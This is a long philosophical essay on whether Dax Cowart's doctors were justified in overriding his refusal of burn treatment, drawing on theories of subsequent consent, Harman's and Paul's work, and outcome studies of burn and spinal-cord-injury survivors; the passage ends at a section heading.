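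Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) starts from the problem that a paternalistic act seems to violate a person's right not to be interfered with. But people can waive their rights by consenting, and Carter thought they could consent after the act as well as before it. If she was right, a doctor could defend forced treatment without claiming that good results justify any means.

Van De Veer (1979) quotes Carter's conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. The subject must have agreed explicitly before the interference, consent to it afterwards, or be disposed to consent afterwards once someone asks him or gives him a relevant piece of information. In her thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) had treated this kind of consent as necessary for justified paternalism, and as sufficient unless someone got it by "warping" the subject's preferences or it rested on missing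 information or a logical error.

Cowart never agreed to the treatment as a whole beforehand, and he refused to approve of it afterwards. When an audience member asked whether he was glad that the doctors had fought his request to die, he said he was not. The only remaining possibility is that he would have consented if he had learned some further fact, but it is hard to think what that fact could be. He knew what the treatment was like and how his life had gone, and he had thought about the question for more than twenty years.

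His treatment therefore fails a condition that Carter considered necessary. She also allowed for temporary incompetence, which she took to include decisions made in great fear or depression. A defender of the doctors could appeal to that, but would have to show that Cowart lacked capacity, and White had found that he had it.

Van De Veer also objected to relying on future consent, since the subject might die in an accident before giving it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that we should decide whether we are judging people by what actually happens or by what they could reasonably expect. A surgeon who operates because of forged consent papers has no actual consent but every reason to think she has it. People who act expecting later consent can be unlucky in the same way, and Chwang sees no reason to treat the two cases differently.

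This gives Cowart's doctors a better defence than Carter's theory does. They could say that they reasonably expected him to approve of his treatment later, and that they are not to blame for failing to foresee that he would be an unusual patient. Some other burn survivors did later approve of their treatment.

But the doctors also needed to expect that Cowart would consent to the treatment, not just that he would be glad of the outcome. Chwang insists that these are different. He discusses Van De Veer's example of a gang that knocks a man out, which stops him boarding a plane that later explodes. The man can be very glad that he missed the plane and still think the gang wronged him. In another of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner is lucky, but he can still ask the prankster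 to pay for the bag.

Chwang takes consenting to something to mean not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or to seek compensation. Cowart minded his treatment very much. His doctors predicted correctly that he would one day be happy to be alive, but Chwang's defence requires them to have had good reason to predict that he would not mind what they did. They might have had such a reason in the first week, but they had much less after he had fought them for months.

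*Weak Paternalism*, a passage on The Victorian Web, offers a possible defense of overriding Cowart's refusals because it does not require later consent. Weak paternalism permits interference with people whose decisions are substantially impaired. Suppose someone seizes a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and the man then condemns the interference. On this view, the rescuer did nothing wrong if he didn't know the man would object, but he may not do it again. Baxter's team in Dallas might claim to have been in the rescuer's position when they first treated Cowart, but not as they repeated the treatment for months while he continued to object.

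Another difficulty is that treatment can produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. According to Phipps-Morgan's *Autonomy and Paternalism* (2012), Carter required that the interference itself not cause the later consent, with brainwashing, distorted preferences and withheld information in mind. Taken literally, this would rule out the later consent of every patient whose life a doctor saves, since none of them could have consented if they had died. Chwang instead considers how the consent came about. A brainwasher bypasses the victim's reasoning, whereas a man pulled back from a bridge can think the matter over and decide for himself.

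Most adaptation looks more like the second process. A blind man who finds out that he can study law revises his opinion of blindness because he has learned something about it. But a survivor's approval of his treatment could have other causes. He may depend on the people who treated him, or find it unbearable to think that he suffered for nothing. His wishes may also have changed so much that he no longer judges by the standards he held when he refused. Chwang admits that he leaves it unclear which causes are acceptable, so a doctor who hears "I'm glad you didn't listen to me" can't always tell whether the patient's approval has an acceptable cause.

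Fading memory can also weaken a survivor's later approval as evidence. Cowart said that even he could no longer fully appreciate what a patient on a burn ward was going through, because the mind "mercifully blocks out much of that pain". The philosopher Peter Gardner raised this worry about subsequent consent in general. Chwang replies that people are also too optimistic about the future, so prior consent has the same problem. This is a fair reply to the claim that subsequent consent can never count, but it doesn't help anyone weigh a particular survivor's approval. Fading memory also makes Cowart's testimony more impressive, because he still said that his survival had required too much suffering even after his memory of the pain had softened.

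Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, rejects subsequent consent outright. In Sun's main example, a patient agrees to an operation to repair his broken nose but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what people will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. Most people would probably agree, even if the patient never complains.

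Sun also discusses a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in pain and fear, begs the surgeon to stop. Tom Dougherty, another philosopher, had argued that the surgeon may carry on because the patient is no longer in a sound state of mind. Sun disagrees, arguing that pain and fear are legitimate reasons for withdrawing consent, and that consent is meant to protect people's experience of their own bodies at the time as well as the plans they make when calm. Sun adds that a surgeon should accept a withdrawal of consent more readily than consent itself, since it is generally much less wrong to leave someone's body alone than to cut into it without consent.

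Cowart would have liked this argument, because the doctors who doubted his refusals attributed them to pain and drugs, but it is weaker in his case than in Sun's. A surgeon who stops too readily may be able to operate the next week, whereas Cowart would have died if the doctors had left his burns untreated. That makes a mistaken decision to stop far more harmful and gives the doctors a stronger reason to check whether he meant his refusals, as White had done by 1974.

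Even if doctors should respect what a patient will want as well as what he wants now, Cowart's earlier and later views agree on who should have decided, because he later wanted the doctors to have obeyed his refusals. The abstract of *Precedent autonomy and subsequent consent* (2004) defends something close to that premise, arguing that the preferences we respect need not always be a person's current ones.

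### Being glad of the life one has

Even if Cowart had told the audience that he was glad the doctors had fought him, that might not have settled whether they should have overridden his refusals. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman explains why in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009).

She begins with a kind of reasoning that nearly everyone uses and that seems sensible. One evening she is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she concludes that she should.

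Harman gives the example of a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that she would love the child and would never wish she had waited, because then this child would not exist. By the same reasoning, she should have a baby now because she will be glad she did. Harman thinks this conclusion is clearly wrong. Harman's other main example is more controversial. The parents of a deaf baby can predict that if they refuse a cochlear implant, they will come to love a deaf adult whose character and friendships owe a great deal to being deaf, and they won't wish that he were someone utterly different. Harman argues that they should still choose the implant.

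She explains the error by identifying the assumption that would lead someone from "I'll be glad" to "I should", which she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't be in a worse position then to know or judge the facts, you should prefer it now.

The corresponding rule for beliefs is plausible. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change from one year to the next, so you can treat your future self as an expert if that self will be at least as well informed as you are now. Harman argues that preferences don't work this way. What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love and what sort of person you are, and both of these change. The young mother loves her child, so it is reasonable for her to prefer the world in which the child exists. The mother's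 preference doesn't show what the girl deciding whether to conceive should prefer, even though the mother isn't confused or misinformed, because the girl doesn't yet love any such child.

Harman therefore thinks someone can reasonably prefer what actually happened while admitting that the alternative would have been better. In a general example close to Cowart's situation, she says it could be unreasonable to want to go through something terrible later this year, even though it would be reasonable afterwards to be glad of the character and lessons that came from it.

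She thinks future gladness can be evidence that a choice was the better one. When she is glad that she worked on her paper, for example, she is glad because working was the better choice. But she argues that this inference can fail if the gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence. It can also fail if the gladness comes from love and attachment, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

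Cowart had plainly become attached to his later life. By 1996 he had friends, a profession and a new name. It would be strange if he didn't value them, but he would probably have valued different friends and a different profession just as much. His attachment to the life he had can't show that it was right to force him into it.

Cowart's case also differs from Harman's examples in an important way. If the girl waits, she will probably have another child later and be glad she waited. She can see that she would be glad either way, so her gladness doesn't tell her which choice is better. If Cowart's doctors had let him die, he could not have been glad or sorry afterwards. We can only hear from the patient who lived, and a patient who lives for decades has a good chance of becoming attached to something.

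Harman's paper also helps explain why Cowart put the question to himself the way he did. She borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You wake up in hospital on Sunday, unable to remember whether you had a very painful operation yesterday or are about to have a less painful one today. Most people would hope they had the worse operation yesterday, because then it would be over. Yet on the Thursday before, anyone would have chosen the less painful one. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable.

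A burn survivor is like the patient on Sunday who learns that his operation is over. He naturally cares less about the pain behind him than about the life he now has, while a patient who is refusing treatment still has the pain ahead of him. When Cowart asked himself whether he would go through it again, he imagined the pain as still to come, as it was when he refused. Asking that is a much better way to judge his refusal than asking whether he was happy in 1996.

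Harman also wonders whether attachment has an opposite, in which someone reasonably regrets a choice because of a horror it led to, even though the choice was best for him in every respect. She considers torture, doubts that it provides a clear case, and leaves the question open. Cowart might be a clear case. Even if we assume that treatment was best for him overall, he was still not glad that doctors had forced it on him, and it is hard to see why that would be unreasonable.

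Harman's argument doesn't count against the value of Cowart's later years. She shows that his preferring the life he had doesn't establish that it was right to save it. But he also said that he was happy, and if he was, then being alive in 1996 was good for him whether or not he was attached to his life.

### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem for the patient's side of the decision. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is a person who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have become vampires say that it is wonderful, but they now judge it by a vampire's tastes.

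Someone facing such a choice can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and choosing the one she prefers. She doesn't know what the new life would be like to live, or whether to judge it by her present values or the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking instead whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like.

Becoming permanently blind and losing the use of one's hands is probably an experience of this kind. If Paul is right, Cowart could not know that he would never want to live like that. But his sighted doctors had not lived like that either, so they couldn't know from their own experience that he would. Her argument also doesn't apply to his objection to the pain, because by the time he talked to White, Cowart knew exactly what the treatment felt like, and knew it better than anyone who wanted him to continue.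 Her suggestion doesn't help much here either, since a man can be curious about life as a blind person and still think that finding out is not worth months in the tank.

Harman replied to Paul in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), which deals mainly with pregnancy and parenthood. She argues that a woman who can't imagine what it is like to be a mother can still decide rationally whether to become one, by relying on what mothers tell her about how valuable it is. People rely on testimony all the time for things they can't check themselves.

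This fits Burt's proposal to bring people in to talk to a new patient. Cowart could have learned from a blind lawyer that blind people practise law, without having to imagine it. Such testimony would have helped him less in judging whether he would like the life. The people who could tell him had already adapted, so he would have had to guess whether he would come to share their values, and decide whether values he didn't yet have should matter to him now. Like the vampire's friends, they could have been sincere and still left him unsure what to do.

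### Adding up the years

The strongest case for the doctors is that Cowart had far more good years than bad ones. This argument doesn't depend on what he later preferred or approved of. It is easiest to assess with numbers, although the weights below are invented and nobody knows how to measure them.

Cowart lived for about 45.8 years after the explosion. Treatment took up 14 months of that, or about 1.2 years. The rest of the seven bad years comes to about 5.8 years, which leaves roughly 39 good ones. Let a good year count as +1, an ordinary bad year as −1, and death as 0. Call the badness of a year of treatment *x*. The total for the life he had is then

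39 − 5.8 − 1.2*x*.

If the doctors had let him die at the start, the total would have been close to 0. Treatment therefore gives the higher total unless 1.2*x* is more than about 33, which would require a year of treatment to be more than about 28 times as bad as a good year is good.

That sounds like an easy win for treatment, but it is less easy on a smaller scale. At 28 to 1, one day of treatment would cancel four good weeks. Some people would give up four ordinary good weeks to avoid a day of what Cowart described as pure hell, although not every hour of his fourteen months can have been as bad as the tankings. The answer also depends heavily on the other assumptions:

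| Assumption | How bad a year of treatment must be for refusal to win (a good year = 1) |
|---|---|
| Seven bad years including treatment, then about 39 good ones | about 28 |
| Ten bad years including treatment, since Winslade says the depression lasted nearly that long | about 23 |
| Good years worth only half as much | about 12 |
| An even chance that he kills himself four years after the explosion | about 13 |
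| Decision made with only four months of treatment left | about 99 |

The 50% chance of suicide is also made up, but Cowart's two suicide attempts show why a doctor in 1973 could not have counted on 39 good years.

The figure for a late decision is a problem for both sides. Stopping treatment can't undo pain already suffered, so that pain no longer counts against continuing, and the calculation increasingly favours treatment as it goes on. A doctor who overrode Cowart in August 1973 would have had a much better argument for overriding him the following summer, but only because she had ignored him the first time. However, White's interview, the best evidence that Cowart had capacity, comes from the period when he had the most to lose and the least pain to avoid by stopping treatment.

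Cowart could have disputed the weights. His remark about the price suggests that he thought no number of good years could make up for the pain, in which case no finite *x* is high enough. That position is extreme, but it isn't silly coming from someone who has had both the pain and the good years.

He didn't need to take it, though, because he could have accepted that *x* was only 10 and that treatment had given him a much better total, and still denied that the doctors were entitled to treat him. The sum compares two possible courses of a life but doesn't cover who may choose between them. The patient in Sun's example was also better off, because he loved his new nose, but the surgeon still had no right to give it to him.

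If doctors could override a capable patient's refusal whenever the good in his later life would outweigh the suffering of treatment, only the old and the dying could count on having their refusals respected. A patient of twenty-five nearly always has decades ahead that would count against his refusal, so the right to refuse would give young people very little protection.

One could argue that a patient's authority over his treatment has limits, and that a big enough gain justifies forcing treatment on even a capable adult. This view is coherent, and Cowart was himself willing to allow a delay, so he didn't think autonomy had to prevail at every moment. But defenders of the view have to say how big the gain must be and how sure of it the doctors must be. They also have to apply their answer to what Baxter's team knew in August 1973, when nobody could have known about the 39 years that followed.

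## Burn survivors who judged their treatment differently

Andrea Rubin's burns were nearly as extensive as Cowart's. While she was in hospital, it was her friends who begged the doctors to let her die, and she now thinks the doctors were right to refuse.

### Andrea Rubin

In 2014 Rubin was forty-nine, lived in Cleveland, Ohio, and had just started a job selling health insurance. One evening, as Gerrek tells it, she was turning round in a car park when a tyre slipped off the paving. Shifting between drive and reverse to free the car caused a spark that set it on fire. The car filled with carbon monoxide and she lost consciousness. She had burns over 58 per cent of her body. Those on her lower right arm were fourth-degree, meaning they went deeper than the skin, and surgeons amputated the arm just below the elbow. She also lost most of her nose and much or all of the sight in one eye, and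 her hair will never grow back.

Hutchinson (2023), in the podcast episode *I Would've Let You Die, Too*, interviewed Rubin and Gerrek, who co-directs the ethics centre at the hospital that treated Rubin. Rubin's face had swollen and was blocking her airway. The hospital called her seventy-nine-year-old father, who agreed to a ventilator and surgery. Then three of her closest friends arrived and told the burn team that she would never want to live like that, and told her father that he obviously didn't know his daughter. One of them grabbed a junior member of the ethics team, shook her and begged her to make the doctors stop torturing Rubin.

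Gerrek said that if the friends had had evidence of Rubin's wishes, such as a text message or a conversation they could recall in detail, her team might have taken it to the father and asked him why he was consenting. The decision would still have been his. The friends had no such evidence, so treatment continued.

Even written evidence of a patient's wishes can mislead. Gerrek described another patient, who had written on envelopes and scraps of paper that he never wanted to be on a breathing machine. When it seemed he might need one for a day or two, his daughter and the ethicists decided that the doctors should use it if he did. He recovered without it, and when his daughter asked what she should do next time, he told her by all means to say yes. He may not have known when he wrote the notes that a breathing machine can be temporary.

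Doctors kept Rubin in an induced coma for about seven weeks, and she drifted in and out of consciousness for another month and a half. She had nineteen operations while sedated and about thirty-nine more over the next five years.

Rubin thinks her friends were right about what she would have said. She told Hutchinson that if someone had described the pain and disfigurement to her in advance, she would have asked the doctors to let her die. She is still close to all three friends and jokes with them that she would have killed them too. But she is very happy to be alive, and Gerrek reports that she firmly believes the burn team would have been wrong to honour a refusal, even one from her. She doesn't think she had the capacity to decide until many weeks after the sedation ended.

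Rubin's approval of her treatment is as clear as subsequent consent can be. But she never refused treatment, so she has not approved of doctors overriding her refusal. Her belief that she would have refused is also a guess. She imagines herself as a healthy woman hearing a list of horrors, and a patient waking up in a burn unit might have answered differently. Rubin accepted treatment from the time she woke up in the burn unit.

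Gerrek has since tried to help Rubin write an advance directive, which states the care she would want if she could not speak for herself. Rubin told her that she would not want to live with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). Gerrek pointed out that Rubin had once thought she would not want to live as she does now, and asked how she could know that quadriplegia was her limit. Rubin admitted that she didn't know. She had adapted to one catastrophic injury but still expected another to make her miserable, though she was less sure because she had been wrong the first time.

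### Rubin and Cowart compared

The biggest difference between the two cases is how much of the treatment each patient was awake for. Rubin's doctors induced the coma partly because burns are so painful, and she had nineteen operations during it. Cowart was conscious for months of tankings. Rubin says her treatment was worth it, but she was unconscious for most of the first two months.

Rubin was in a lot of pain afterwards. Gerrek writes that it was excruciating when nurses took off her dressings and cleaned the wounds. But Rubin felt the nurses were doing what they could to ease her pain. They gave her medication, played her favourite music and sang with her, and there was a surprising amount of joking. Cowart, by contrast, compared his doctors to a parent telling a young child to obey.

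Rubin came to think of the burn team as family. When her scalp wouldn't heal and the physicians wanted to try something riskier, a nurse practitioner thought of the treatment that helped. The same nurse travelled to another state in her own time to attend Rubin's first public talk. This kindness is hard to separate from the pain control, since Rubin says she could bear the pain largely because she trusted the people causing it. Cowart might have borne more from people he trusted, as he did when he agreed to the operation on his hand.

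Rubin doubts that patients with injuries like hers and Cowart's can make medical decisions in the early stages. White's finding about Cowart's capacity came much later, so it doesn't contradict her.

Rubin's father made a decision that she could not make, and the people who disagreed with him were reporting what they thought she would want. Ada Cowart, by contrast, consented to treatment that her son was refusing aloud. Rubin's case is therefore good support for treating an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody can document, but much weaker support for treating a conscious patient who objects.

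### Brewster's six patients

Because one patient's gratitude can't show what burn survivors in general think, Gerrek also relies on a 2006 study by the physician Luke Brewster and two colleagues, who interviewed people two to nine years after flame injuries. Their burns covered 61 per cent of the body on average, in the same range as Rubin's and Cowart's.

All of the survivors thought informed consent had been unrealistic at the time of the injury. They believed the capacity for it came back gradually, as they recovered function and began to understand their injuries. They thought that in an emergency doctors should do whatever was medically best, and that patients should at first follow orders. None thought withdrawing life support would have been right in their own case. Two said the decision belonged to the patient, but that doctors should discourage withdrawal. All were comfortable with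 what others had decided for them in intensive care.

According to Parsi and Winslade, the study had six patients, all treated at Loyola University Medical Center near Chicago. Six people can agree by chance. If one in four of all such survivors thought that doctors should have let them die, a random sample of six would still include none of them about 18 per cent of the time (0.75^6). The six may not have been a random sample either, since the study's title calls them a "selected" population.

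Unanimity about consent is more persuasive than unanimity about withdrawing support, because on consent these patients were all describing their own experience. Another survivor, David Jayne, wrote in 1979 that he hadn't really grasped his condition for at least three weeks, and possibly a month. Memories of the first days after a severe burn are not very reliable, but his memory of being confused is some evidence that he was.

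We can learn little from Brewster's patients about someone who refuses treatment for months. They thought capacity returned with time, a view compatible with honouring a refusal once the patient has regained it. The two who said the decision was the patient's came close to the position Cowart accepted in his conversation with Burt.

### Asking patients in the first hours

In 1977 the nurse Sharon Imbus and the physician Bruce Zawacki described how staff at their burn centre in Los Angeles asked patients who arrived with burns that nobody had ever survived what sort of care they wanted.

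TIME's *Choosing Death* describes a woman with burns over 95 per cent of her body who asked a doctor if she was going to die. He said he couldn't predict the future, but survival in a case like hers was unprecedented. She could have ordinary care, mainly painkillers and intravenous fluids, or the fullest possible treatment, with machines to prolong her life. She chose ordinary care and died quietly within hours.

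The doctor told her a fact about earlier patients and let her draw her own conclusion. He also had to do it quickly. According to *The Four-Quadrant Approach to Ethical Issues in Burn Care* (Teven and Gottlieb, 2018), Imbus and Zawacki thought that patients often have a lucid period straight after the injury, when they are calm and composed, and that doctors should get informed consent then if they can. If the staff had started maximum treatment before asking, a patient like her might never have been able to answer.

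Other clinicians and some burn survivors disagree, because they think nobody can take in a life-and-death choice so soon after such an injury, however calm they seem. Teven and Gottlieb, burn surgeons in Chicago, mostly agree with them. In their experience, patients and families are unlikely to make properly informed decisions at this stage. Their team makes the emergency decisions while explaining the situation to everyone, and includes the patient as soon as he or she can take part.

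Both sides could be right about different decisions. The woman in Los Angeles had to choose between dying within hours and trying a treatment that had never saved anyone with such burns. She could make that choice without knowing what it is like to live with scars or without fingers. Cowart's burns were survivable, so a refusal in his first week would have depended partly on predicting what decades of disability would be like, and he was in no position to predict that well. An early lucid period, if it exists, therefore helps much more with her decision than with his.

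Teven and Gottlieb give the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has burns over 70 per cent of the body, has the capacity to make medical decisions, and refuses blood. They would normally cut away the burned skin and graft early, but to work around this refusal they might operate in stages to limit the bleeding. Such a refusal rests on a belief the patient held before the fire, so an inaccurate prediction of life with burns wouldn't undermine it.

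The Los Angeles practice can also perpetuate the evidence it relies on. If every patient with burns that nobody had survived chose ordinary care, there would never be a first survivor, and doctors would go on truthfully telling patients that survival was unprecedented. In practice, some patients choose full treatment and other hospitals try harder, so the limit of survivable burns shifts. In 1998, Patty Tweedle survived burns over 86 per cent of her body.

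### Living with massive burns

Recent evidence on how people do after massive burns is mixed, and the results depend a good deal on which part of life the researchers ask about. Rubin's happiness and Brewster's six interviews would matter less if large studies showed that most people do well, or that most do badly.

Grobowski, Morumganti and colleagues (2026), in *Physical and Mental Health Recovery After Large Burn Injuries*, followed 1,113 American adults for up to five years. They compared people with burns covering 20 to 49.9 per cent of the body, 50 to 69.9 per cent, and 70 per cent or more. Larger burns led to a bigger loss of physical health, with more pain and more difficulty with everyday tasks. But mental health scores did not differ by burn size, and the group with the largest burns showed a significant recovery in mental health at two years.

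Mental health was similar across the three groups, although most people would expect a burn over three-quarters of the body to be far worse to live with than one over a quarter. All three groups had serious burns, so the similarity doesn't mean that their mental health was as good as it would have been without a burn.

Kaur, Grobowski and colleagues (2026), in *Mental and Social Health Recovery After Massive Burn Injuries*, found that depression and anxiety among 816 adult survivors stayed slightly above the national average. Those with burns covering at least 70 per cent of the body reported the least ability to take part in social roles at every point after the injury. Kaur and colleagues describe an overall improvement, though depression and anxiety did not change significantly between six months and two years. The two teams share many members and seem to have used the same group of patients,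 so neither study independently confirms the other.

*Quality of Life in Burn Survivors Post-Discharge* (Ungureanu, Trandafir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider literature on adults. One analysis it describes pooled patients from several studies and scored their health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. The average score rose from 0.27 soon after the burn to 0.80 at two years, compared with 0.856 in the general population. Most of the gain came in the first six months.

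An average of 0.80 sounds close to normal, but it includes many people with much smaller burns than Cowart's. Several outcomes also stay poor for a long time:

- **Pain and itching.** About a third of survivors have chronic pain. In groups followed for more than ten years, over half did, and 80 per cent still had itching.
- **Anxiety and depression.** These remained worse than normal for up to seven years. *Life Satisfaction After Burn Injury*, a 2024 review, puts the share of patients with a chronic psychiatric condition after a burn at about one-third.
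- **Work.** About 28 per cent never return to any job, and only 37 per cent go back to their old one without adjustments within two years.
- **Hands.** Among people with burns over more than half the body, poor hand function predicts poor physical quality of life.

Survivors differ in life satisfaction more than the averages suggest. Ungureanu and colleagues report that it stays roughly stable for about 60 per cent of patients over the two years after the injury, while for about 40 per cent it starts low and falls. Patients in the declining group were more likely to be older, male or unhappy with their appearance, or to have been out of work or had psychiatric treatment before the burn. According to the 2024 review, patients' well-being depended more on their health before the burn than on its severity.

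A burn doctor could fairly tell a new patient that many people with massive burns recover their mental health and that the size of the burn poorly predicts who will, but not that he will almost certainly be glad to have been treated. Many of these studies follow patients for no more than two years, and at that point Cowart himself would probably have been in the declining 40 per cent.

### The patients nobody can ask

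All this evidence comes from people who lived. Patients whose refusals doctors honoured have died, so researchers can ask only survivors how they now judge their treatment.

A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. A hundred patients with severe burns ask their doctors to stop treatment. The doctors honour thirty of the refusals, and those patients die. They override the other seventy, but twenty of these die in hospital after weeks of treatment they didn't want. Of the fifty who go home, five later kill themselves and twenty never answer a researcher's letter. Of the twenty-five who answer, twenty say they are glad the doctors ignored them.

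The researcher can truthfully report that 80 per cent of those who replied were glad. But a doctor deciding whether to override a refusal needs to know how often overriding one turns out well. In this example, it turned out well for between twenty and forty of the seventy patients, or 29 to 57 per cent, depending on what the twenty who never replied would have said. Nobody can find out whether the thirty patients whose refusals the doctors honoured would have been glad to be treated. If the doctors mostly honoured the refusals of the patients with the worst injuries, those thirty would probably have been less glad than the rest.

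Real surveys also miss many patients. *Assessment of Health-Related Quality of Life in Postburn Adult Survivors* (Petrou, Papas and colleagues, 2025) includes answers from 70 of the 135 patients admitted to a burns intensive care unit in Cyprus over about four years. *Life after Burn, Part I* (Hutter, Smolle and Kamolz, 2022), an Austrian study, had a response rate of 33 per cent. People who are depressed may ignore a questionnaire about their burns, but so may people who have recovered and would rather not think about them. The missing answers could therefore shift the result in either direction. Leaving out patients who went through treatment they didn't want and died anyway can shift it only towards a more favourable view of treatment.

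A more important gap for Cowart's case is that most of the survivors in these studies probably never refused treatment for long, if at all. Even Larson, the head of the Galveston burn unit, found Cowart's persistent refusal unusual. The surveys therefore support a claim about burn patients in general, many of whom consented or were unconscious, but Cowart's doctors needed to know about patients who kept refusing. Cowart is one of the few such patients whose later opinion anyone has recorded in detail, and he did not approve of his treatment.

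Because only survivors can be asked, "burn patients are later glad" is true, at best, of many of those who survive and reply. This doesn't show that the patients who died would have been miserable, and some of them would surely have ended up as happy as Rubin. Asking only survivors also doesn't exclude every complaint, since Cowart lived and complained for forty-five years.

### Gerrek's objection and the reply

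Gerrek mainly objects that bioethicists have focused on one burn patient, Cowart, whose case has received far more attention than any other. She thinks it is probably the main reason so many people believe burn units are too paternalistic, and that those who generalise from it may let patients die who would have gone on to have good and happy lives.

Gerrek contrasts Cowart's view with those of others, including Rubin, Brewster's patients and Patty Tweedle, who credits her family, friends and hospital staff with getting her through. She also quotes the sister of a man with burns over 54 per cent of his body, who called the staff amazing. That story comes from the hospital's own website, which was unlikely to publish an angry one. Gerrek works at Rubin's hospital, and a burn unit's ethicist is more likely to hear from patients who stayed on good terms with it, though this is no reason to doubt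 what Rubin says.

Gerrek quotes Imbus and Zawacki on how their staff worked as a team to show that burn units try to work with patients and families. The same unit asked patients within hours of a burn whether they wanted full treatment, so a unit can evidently be collaborative and still let a patient choose to die. Rubin thinks patients can't make that decision so soon after a burn.

Parsi and Winslade accept that ethicists should listen to a variety of patients, but reply that forty years of advances in medicine and bioethics separate Rubin's case from Cowart's. They add that staff managed her pain well, while his pain felt like "being skinned alive". They take Brewster's findings as a reason to engage with each patient as an individual with his or her own values, and still think it is clear in hindsight that doctors should have respected Cowart's views.

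Their point about pain is correct, but it also supports Gerrek. If Rubin is content with her treatment because her pain was better controlled, her contentment can't show that Cowart should have endured his. Cowart's refusal also isn't evidence of what a patient in a modern burn unit would want, because that patient may be in much less pain.

Gerrek is right that Cowart is a poor guide to how most burn patients will feel. But whether Cowart had the authority to refuse treatment doesn't depend on how many other patients are grateful for theirs.

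## Early and later views after spinal cord injury and in locked-in syndrome

A break high in the neck can paralyse all four limbs (quadriplegia or tetraplegia) and can leave a person unable to breathe without a ventilator. Within days, some patients ask their doctors to switch it off. Those doctors face much the same question as Cowart's did, except that life on a ventilator usually involves nothing as painful as the tankings. These patients probably refuse treatment less because of pain and more because of how they expect to live with paralysis, so the accuracy of their expectations matters more.

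Most of the evidence comes from healthy people imagining being paralysed or from paralysed people describing their lives years later. Very little of it follows the same person from an early request to die to a later opinion of that request.

### What emergency staff imagined

In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues surveyed nurses, technicians and doctors who worked in emergency care at three trauma centres. Of the 233 people they approached, 153 completed the questionnaire. Only 18 per cent imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury. Among 128 people who had survived an injury high on the spinal cord, 92 per cent were glad to be alive.

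The staff were equally pessimistic about quality of life. Seventeen per cent expected theirs to be average or better if they had such an injury, while 86 per cent of the survivors said theirs was. Since 92 per cent of the survivors were glad to be alive, at least a few must have been glad despite rating their quality of life below average. Twenty-two per cent of the staff would want nothing done to ensure their own survival after such an injury, and another 23 per cent would want only pain relief. The staff treat patients in the first hour, and 41 per cent of them thought that resuscitation after severe spinal cord injury was too aggressive.

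The survivors had given their answers in earlier research. Gerhart and Corbet (1995), in *Uninformed Consent*, cite the same 92 per cent from a survey of 216 people with high quadriplegia, many of whom depended on ventilators long term. The 128 may be a subgroup of them. Gerhart and Corbet also give results from a set of questions about self-esteem, which the staff answered twice, once as themselves and once as they imagined they would feel after the injury:

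| Share who say that they | Staff, as themselves | People with high spinal cord injuries | Staff, imagining the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| have worth as a person | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| are broadly satisfied with themselves | 95% | 72% | 57% |
| sometimes feel useless | 50% | 73% | 91% |
| sometimes think they are no good | 26% | 39% | 83% |

The staff were badly wrong about feelings of worthlessness but closer on self-satisfaction. They correctly expected satisfaction to be lower after injury, but they imagined a drop of 38 percentage points, whereas the injured group was only 23 points less likely than the staff to be satisfied with themselves.

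Neither comparison shows whether anyone changed their mind. The staff were uninjured, and the comparison doesn't show what the survivors had expected in the first week after their injuries. A newly paralysed man might be gloomier than a nurse answering a survey, or he might already have noticed that some things still matter to him. The survey is good evidence that emergency staff shouldn't trust their own picture of life with quadriplegia, but only indirect evidence of how their patients picture it.

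### The patients at Southport

Gardner, Theocleous and colleagues (1985), in *Ventilation or dignified death for patients with high tetraplegia*, studied all 37 patients whom one English spinal injuries centre had treated with a ventilator between 1968 and 1984. Sixteen had died, thirteen of them without leaving hospital. Gardner interviewed the other 21 between one and fifteen years after they were injured.

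Thirteen patients were glad to be alive, one was not, and seven were undecided. Gardner also asked whether they would prefer to die if they temporarily needed a ventilator again. Eighteen said they would want the ventilator, including six of the seven who were undecided about being alive. Cowart, by contrast, was glad to be alive but still opposed the treatment that had saved him. So researchers can't infer a person's answer to one of these questions from their answer to the other.

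Gerhart and Corbet later described this study as a survey of 37 survivors, but sixteen of the 37 had died. The thirteen people who said they were glad make up 62 per cent of the survivors but only 35 per cent of the patients the centre had ventilated. A doctor deciding whether to start a ventilator needs the second figure as well.

None of the 37 went home on a ventilator. Gardner interviewed people who had recovered enough to breathe unaided and asked them about temporary ventilation, so we can't learn much from their answers about someone who will need a ventilator for life. The larger American survey is more useful for that.

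Fifteen of the 21 thought that the doctor alone should not decide about ventilation. Gardner and colleagues say these patients had usually realised that another hospital might have let them die, and wanted a say so that doctors couldn't give up on them. This differs from Cowart's reason for wanting a say, which was to refuse treatment.

The relatives' opinions changed too. Most were glad of the decision to ventilate, but four of the six young wives with small children thought that both they and their husbands would have been better off without it, though all six had supported it at first. Gardner and colleagues say that relatives' views usually change in the opposite direction from patients' views. A wife's early opinion may therefore be a poor guide to her later one.

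### The argument for waiting

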